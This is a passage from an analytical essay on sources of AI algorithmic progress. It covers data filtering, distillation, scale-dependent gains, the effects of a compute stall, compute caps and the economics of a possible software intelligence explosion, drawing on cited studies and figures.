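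There is stronger evidence that text alone can make a large difference. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the training recipe fixed at each of five scales and changed only the dataset. It started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and included 416 experiments with models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues found that scoring every document with a simple classifier and keeping the best 10% worked better than more elaborate filters. The examples used to train the classifier mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks when the classifier's examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, compared with 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of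 limited use in choosing training text.

Evidently, "quality" here depends a lot on what the tests require, as Millidge argues. The researchers checked the selected text for leaked questions from two of the tests, and removing the overlaps they found didn't lower the scores. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the text may still resemble the tests in a more general way.

They then compared their models with Meta's:

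| Model | Training tokens | Exam questions (MMLU) | 22 tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| Filtered web text, 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |
| Filtered web text plus code and mathematics, 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |

The first filtered model used about 7 times less compute than Llama 2. It did better on exam questions but worse on the full set of 53 tasks, so the saving depends on the test. The other filtered model came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute. Part of that saving probably doesn't come from data quality, because Meta trained a fairly small model on an enormous amount of text, and the last few trillion tokens bring less improvement than the first. Meta's training recipes also differ from the one in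 these experiments, so these comparisons are less controlled than those within the study.

The ranking of datasets was fairly stable across scales. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from the smallest models and 0.98 with scores from models of about 3 billion. Researchers can therefore compare datasets with little compute, although the size of the gain may change with scale. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the point that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error.

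Better training text helps explain the fast rates of progress estimated from benchmarks, but it less convincingly explains the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues. They measured prediction error on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text, where training on more mathematics and code would probably help very little. In their fit, however, most of the gain came from more efficient use of text rather than of parameters. Anson Ho considers this weak evidence, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

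### The teacher's compute

Some of the gain from data comes from uncounted compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that actually came next.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which preserved 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of about 33×, but only for someone who already has BERT. If BERT's own training is included, producing one student takes 103% of BERT's compute, so there is no saving. If ten students share the teacher, each one accounts for 13% of BERT's compute, a gain of about 8×.

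Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without necessarily advancing the frontier. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can't get greater capabilities from the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can make catch-up progress look very fast while frontier progress stays slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the efficiency gain in running models, as opposed to training them.

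Synthetic data, or model-generated text, raises the same problem when a large model writes it for a smaller one. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on such text, and Millidge cites them as evidence of how much a model of fixed size can gain from better data. Still, uncounted compute can't fully explain the fast trends. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude models built with distillation or synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

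Neither account describes distillation well, because the student benefits from compute that someone else already used on the teacher. Distillation doesn't remove a fault in the student or make compute more productive in general.

### Removing text and adding it

Filtering looks like the removal of a hindrance. If half the tokens in a dataset teach the model nothing, half the training compute is wasted, and removing those tokens gives a gain of 2× at every budget. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) supports this reading, concluding that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text on a large scale, not by picking out a tiny "golden" subset.

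In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge explains that a model learns common patterns first and rarer ones later. From ordinary web pages, it learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any difficult mathematics. Carefully chosen new text can bring the wanted skills "closer to the surface", so a smaller model can learn them with less training.

Suppose a model needs a billion tokens of worked mathematics to learn some skill. If one in 10,000 web tokens is worked mathematics, the model has to read 10 trillion tokens. If one in ten is, it has to read only 10 billion, which takes a thousandth of the compute with the same model size, architecture and optimiser.

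Better data can be described as removing a hindrance only if the old web text already contained the information. If experts write down previously unpublished reasoning, a model may be unable to learn it from the old text with any amount of compute. In that case the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value, so the multiplier account can't describe it either. This kind of data comes closest to an innovation that adds something the older method never had.

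Millidge also expects that training on ordinary web text will improve models' performance on difficult mathematics more and more slowly as models grow. The gain from well-targeted text would then increase with compute. Ho agrees that better data could change the slope.

### Filtering for larger models

The gain from filtering general web text may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han reason that junk takes up capacity that small models need, while a large model can absorb it and still learn the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and frontier models need a lot of it. Developers train them on up to 100 times Hoffmann's recommended number of tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

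The filtered dataset from Li and colleagues has 3.8 trillion tokens. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the dataset. Earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of different sizes on the original sample and on each filtered version for as long as more training helped. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat those trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample produced better models than all five filtered versions after enough training.

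The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which long runs had to repeat hundreds of times, so it isn't surprising that training on the unfiltered sample worked better. But the unfiltered sample also worked better than the text left by a filter that kept half of it. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words were in random order, presumably because the words that appear together still carry some information about the subject. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. They proved that a much simpler linear model behaves this way.

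From experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, researchers predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered, will beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute they cite for today's largest runs, so filtering should remain worthwhile for now. The prediction is a very long extrapolation and covers only ordinary Transformers, not mixture-of-experts models.

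Other studies also find that the best filter depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises earlier methods for setting the threshold without considering how much compute the model will use. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) finds that, with less compute, repeating good documents can be better than adding weaker ones. A filter that helps a small model could therefore hinder a large one by discarding text it could have used.

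The 12.0× gain from data is therefore a poor guide to the gain at the frontier, where the largest runs use about 50 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's. If filtering helps less and better recipes help more as compute grows, model research could contribute more than filtering at the frontier, even though data contributed much more in their small models. Data could still contribute more at the frontier if it included text written to teach rare skills, but their experiment covered public web collections and didn't test whether synthetic text can extend them without making models worse.

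## Whether gains would continue if training compute stopped growing

Training budgets can't go on growing about fourfold a year indefinitely. Chips, electricity or money could run short, or governments could limit the size of training runs. One argument holds that algorithmic progress would then slow down too:

1. Most past gains came from scale-dependent changes, above all the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.
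2. Once developers have adopted such a change, its gain over the older method grows only if compute grows.
3. Measured algorithmic progress would therefore slow if compute stopped growing.

The first premise rests mainly on Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of the gain they could account for to two scale-dependent changes. Forethought reports that the group's extrapolated curves suggest a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 if budgets grow as they did, but only 155× if every model gets 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the fixed budget, efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the one-time replacement of the LSTM, so the later years would show very little progress at that budget.

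The second premise follows from the algebra of scaling curves, because if two algorithms' curves are fixed, the distance between them at a given compute budget is fixed too. The argument's weak point is its conclusion, which assumes that no new algorithm makes up for the lack of growth in training compute.

A new algorithm with a steeper line can bring a large gain at a fixed budget if that budget is far above the point where its line crosses the current algorithm's. For example, the largest runs might stay at 10²⁶ FLOP while the current scaling exponent is 0.10. A new algorithm with an exponent of 0.12 that performs the same as the current one at 10²⁰ FLOP would need a tenth of the compute to match the current one's performance at 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain would stay at 10× while budgets stayed the same, but another such idea would bring another gain.

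DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with limited compute can benefit from scale-dependent ideas. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. He credits a memory-saving form of attention, mixture-of-experts and lower-precision arithmetic, and observes that the most important of these work best at scale. (Chip-hours also depend on how well engineers use the chips, so the elevenfold difference isn't a compute-equivalent gain.)

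Some of the predicted slowdown would be an artifact of measurement. The Transformer's scaling line already includes its growing lead over the LSTM, so a forecaster who starts from that line and assumes constant compute doesn't need to subtract anything more for the slowdown. The forecaster would go wrong by applying a rate of 3× a year, measured while budgets were growing, to a period when they aren't.

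### Progress at a fixed budget

Since May 2024, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, have tried to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss on a set dataset as fast as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 post from Gundlach's team, estimates that algorithms improved by about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed. Performing fewer operations accounted for most of the time saved, and faster software contributed relatively little.

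Patel and Han's experiments at small fixed budgets gave almost the same rate, 1.57× a year, although their figure includes gains from better training text. Both rates are well below 3× a year but far above the 9% a year that remains when the scale-dependent changes are removed from Gundlach and colleagues' gain. A tenfold gain takes about five years at 1.6× a year, compared with about two years at 3×.

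These figures may overstate the gains that would continue if training compute stopped growing. The newer recipes could use ideas that others had found while compute budgets were growing. A contest with one small target also rewards tricks that may not carry over to other models.

Many small, scale-invariant gains might keep progress fast. Amodei says that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2×. Six of these would multiply to 3×, but gains overlap. The four Transformer refinements that should have given 3.55× in combination gave 1.33× by one measure and 2.7× by another. With that much overlap, a company would need between 8 and 27 of the 1.2× improvements a year to reach 3×.

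Better data is a more promising source of progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge asks forecasters to count data separately from algorithms. The distinction matters here because a company can improve its training text without making its training runs larger. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do, though he says better data could also change the slope.

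Ho's observation is good evidence against the claim that progress stops when training runs stop growing. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue if total compute stopped growing, because companies also use chips to run experiments, generate synthetic text and let models reason for longer. Ho doesn't measure how much these other uses contributed.

Data may also become harder to improve. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly drew on skill that people already had, by filtering text, paying experts for demonstrations or building exercises from existing software. Once models surpass the best human experts, developers will have to create better examples than any that exist. Reinforcement learning already does this in some areas, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Forethought therefore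 expects a slowdown rather than a halt, but reinforcement learning uses compute, which would be scarce if training compute stopped growing.

### How close current methods are to a limit

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes concludes that engineering for particular chips can't bring exponential gains for ever. A chip can't exceed its maximum speed, and a computer can't store a number in less than one bit. He guesses that engineers with a fixed set of chips and a fixed training method might eventually gain 20× over a hasty first attempt, and perhaps 3× over a version that has already had many months of work. Recent large runs achieve about 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, so better utilisation could bring at most another 2.5×.

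This limit is real, but it says little about algorithmic progress measured in FLOP, for which nobody knows where the limit lies.

Byrnes also presents a broader claim as a debate between two schools. The first, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine learning problem very quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Christiano guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the field's best results within about three years, given 2017's hardware, data and software tools.

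The opposing school thinks there are very many possible improvements. In Byrnes's description, finding them takes many thousands of person-years, and together they improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. If this is right, researchers could keep making progress for a long time on the same chips.

Byrnes mostly agrees with the first school. He thinks changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have brought a gain of less than 10×, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's advice. He doesn't regard this history as very strong evidence, and part of it is in doubt. He counts mixture-of-experts as a gain of 2× or 3×, but Forethought cites estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, the higher of which would exceed the 10× limit he puts on all these changes combined.

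He also makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which people do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. He notes that Christiano doesn't make this exception. The largest gain on record came from replacing the LSTM, so it matters a lot whether that was a paradigm shift. Without a rule for deciding what counts as one, a defender of the first school can exempt every large gain by calling it a paradigm shift.

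A supporter of the hindrance account can instead reply that growth in compute creates new obstacles. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models learn if "you get the obstacles out of their way", and said later in the conversation that compute can be blocked without anyone noticing. For example, Kaplan's split of compute between model size and text wasted little at 10¹⁸ FLOP but a great deal at 10²⁴. Byrnes himself says that companies work hard just to keep chip utilisation from falling as their clusters grow.

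If larger training runs keep exposing new faults, repairs could continue for decades without running out. But if training runs stopped growing, researchers would be left with the faults already present at that size. This reply therefore weakens Byrnes's argument for a limit, but strengthens the argument about a compute stall.

Nobody knows how many unnoticed faults remain at today's budgets. Forethought imagines separate pools of improvements, each becoming useful at a certain level of compute and then gradually being used up by researchers. Few people have had access to the largest budgets, and only for a short time, so the newest pool could still contain many improvements. Under this model, progress would continue for some time after compute stopped growing and then fade.

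### The compute needed to find improvements

Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, it estimates the total operations in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
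|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of dividing training among chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The compute needed to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year among innovations that required a significant amount. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips can't explain the increase. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop.

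Even so, Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under very strict limits, whether the cap was the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The Transformer's inventors used about a hundredth of the computing speed of eight H100s, so an idea whose benefit grows with scale can evidently be discovered with little compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction to Kaplan's advice by training Chinchilla, which alone took about 15,000 times as much compute as all the Transformer paper's experiments.

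Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work that checked whether an innovation still helped in larger models. It also gives every innovation the same weight, so half of the innovations need not account for half of the gain. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, and a cap might have steered them towards ideas that need less of it.

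Some people in the field take the stronger view that ideas are plentiful and algorithmic progress comes essentially from using compute for trial and error. If so, progress would stagnate soon after compute did. Barnett's data are evidence against this as a general rule, since a quarter of the innovations in them used a negligible number of operations. But most of those were faster ways of getting mathematically identical results, and testing whether a new architecture learns better still requires training it.

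The answer also depends on which kind of compute stops growing. If only the largest training runs were capped, researchers could still run many small experiments, and the supply of chips for them could keep growing. Companies with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between experiments, training and serving customers.

Small experiments can make an innovation look better or worse than it would at large scale. Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, so a small test would have made the method look useless.

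A participant in the discussion of Josephson's article replied that careful researchers could in principle predict a large gain at scale from small or even negative results in small models. Researchers do this when they fit scaling curves, but an unnoticed flaw in the small experiments can distort the prediction, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues.

Larger experiments can also make up for researchers' lack of skill. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a terrible version would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might need 100 times less compute than the LSTM, while a good version would need 1,000 times less. When an improvement is worth only 1.3×, researchers have to tune both methods carefully to detect it.

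### Small developers, large developers and caps

A scale-dependent innovation helps a developer with a large compute budget more than one with a small budget. In the earlier example of two algorithms with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, switching to the steeper one is equivalent to multiplying compute by 32 for a small developer with 10²⁰ FLOP and by 316 for a large one with 10²⁴ FLOP. If both switch, the large developer's lead, measured in compute under the old algorithm, grows from 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

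MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary by the group behind Gundlach and colleagues' study, reaches the same conclusion. Most of the innovations the group tested have small, scale-invariant benefits that total less than 10×, so efficiency at small scales has improved by orders of magnitude less than the headline figures suggest.

That conclusion concerns models trained from scratch on the same text. A small developer can also copy published methods, learn from the output of larger models and use better data, which explains why Scher measured such fast catch-up progress. Knowing that something is possible helps too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other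 companies followed within months, some with several times less training compute. But according to the article, such effects are probably not enough to close the gap with leading developers.

If the largest training runs stopped growing but smaller ones did not, smaller developers would catch up as chips improved. With chip performance per dollar growing 1.3× a year, a developer with a constant budget and a tenth of the frontier's compute would reach the frontier's level of compute in about nine years. Along the way, it would get the scale-dependent gains that larger developers already had.

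Scale dependence also changes the case for legal limits on training. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and it also recommends restricting algorithmic research. Over ten years, a rate of 3× a year would make a run at the cap about 59,000 times as effective. The factor would be 110 at the speedrun's 1.6× a year and about 2.4 at 9% a year. If the lower rates are right, the cap works much better and there is less need to restrict research.

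Forethought is more doubtful about a plan called *AI 2040*, in which training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. More compute would make scale-dependent improvements larger and easier to notice, so it would be hard to stop people from finding them.

Barnett, by contrast, concludes from his data that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two positions are compatible if researchers under a compute cap could still discover many innovations but would gain less from each.

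### A software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more research, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. In this scenario, compute stops growing while the research workforce becomes far larger.

The central quantity is the return on research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the amount of automated research that the same chips can do, so the next doubling takes less time. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

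Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must improve in both capability and efficiency. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, and extra work on one can't fully replace work on another. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency rises, people eventually become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. Under his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited compute would increase research output only about sixfold. If only capability rises, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

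He estimates capability growth from the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After removing the part due to growing training compute, he gets a return of 3.45, comfortably above 1. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. He measures growth in log points, the change in the natural logarithm, so efficiency growth of 0.92 a year means multiplying by e^0.92, or about 2.5. Research input, which he measures by the number of staff at leading companies, grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold:

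return on efficiency = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of input values from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. His firmer finding is that the outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, since knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

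The rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to 1.17, which comes from the falling price of running openly available models. The other three each get a sixth of the weight: 0.99 from Ho and colleagues, 0.92 from image classifiers, and 0.09 from the scale-invariant part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain. Because the average combines a rate that excludes scale-dependent gains with rates that include them, it only partly shows what would happen if training compute stopped growing. The table shows the results of using a single rate instead of the average, with research input still growing by 0.86.

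| Efficiency rate used | Log points a year | Return on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant changes only | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 1.6× a year | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Tadepalli's average, 2.5× a year | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 10× a year | 2.30 | 2.68 |

Counting only the scale-invariant rate, doubling all research to date would raise efficiency by about 7%, but an explosion requires at least 100%. This calculation is too pessimistic to serve as a forecast because it assumes no new scale-dependent ideas and no better data. It also divides a rate from 2012–2023 by staff growth since late 2022. Still, it shows that the knife-edge result depends on counting gains that may have needed growing compute.

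Tadepalli's model can't answer that question because it mainly concerns the efficiency of running models. The only compute in it is what automated researchers run on, and he says it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, addresses experiments directly. He starts from a standard economic formula for the pace of progress Y, given compute K and research labour L:

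Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three equal 1 today, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however many researchers there are. At ρ = −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's pace. It is 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so compute would hardly matter early in an explosion but could matter a lot later. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Researchers could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. And if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models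 of a given capability.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute those experiments need. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

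Scale dependence undermines this reply. If much of the measured trend came from the Transformer's lead over older methods growing with scale, the trend would have looked steady even while researchers were finding fewer new improvements. Davidson needs evidence that researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate, and a measured gain over an old reference algorithm doesn't provide it.

Direct estimates depend on the same disagreement. Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and Wu that measured how easily AI companies substitute between labour and compute. The two were good substitutes when the study counted all research compute, but not substitutes at all when it counted only experiments near the frontier.

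Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Anson Ho puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%. He thinks new ideas whose benefits grow steeply with scale, or enough small ideas, are probably hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. But he doesn't rule out that a huge number of very capable AI researchers could make that much progress, perhaps by building better training exercises.

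Forethought has since conceded that scale-dependent algorithms are a serious obstacle. Its article on data suggests that progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve the return on research and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Tadepalli collects published central estimates of this return that range from 0.83 to 1.89, and halving them would bring them all below 1.

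Ho points to an error in the other direction. Some of the earlier estimates assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year, and he now thinks 10× is closer. Since the return is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, that change would roughly double the estimated return and cancel the halving. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence.

The timing of a stall could matter as much as the average rate. Forethought observes that if each level of compute makes new algorithms useful, an explosion in software progress that begins after training runs reach 10³² FLOP might find many improvements unavailable to researchers working at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past progress with less compute would then be a poor guide to how far software could improve on the larger stock of chips.

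Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, one that needs little compute and doesn't get its abilities from training data. If people quickly approach the best efficiency their hardware allows, as the first school believes, they would get most of the new method's benefit soon after discovering it. There could then be a sudden jump even if today's models have little room to improve.
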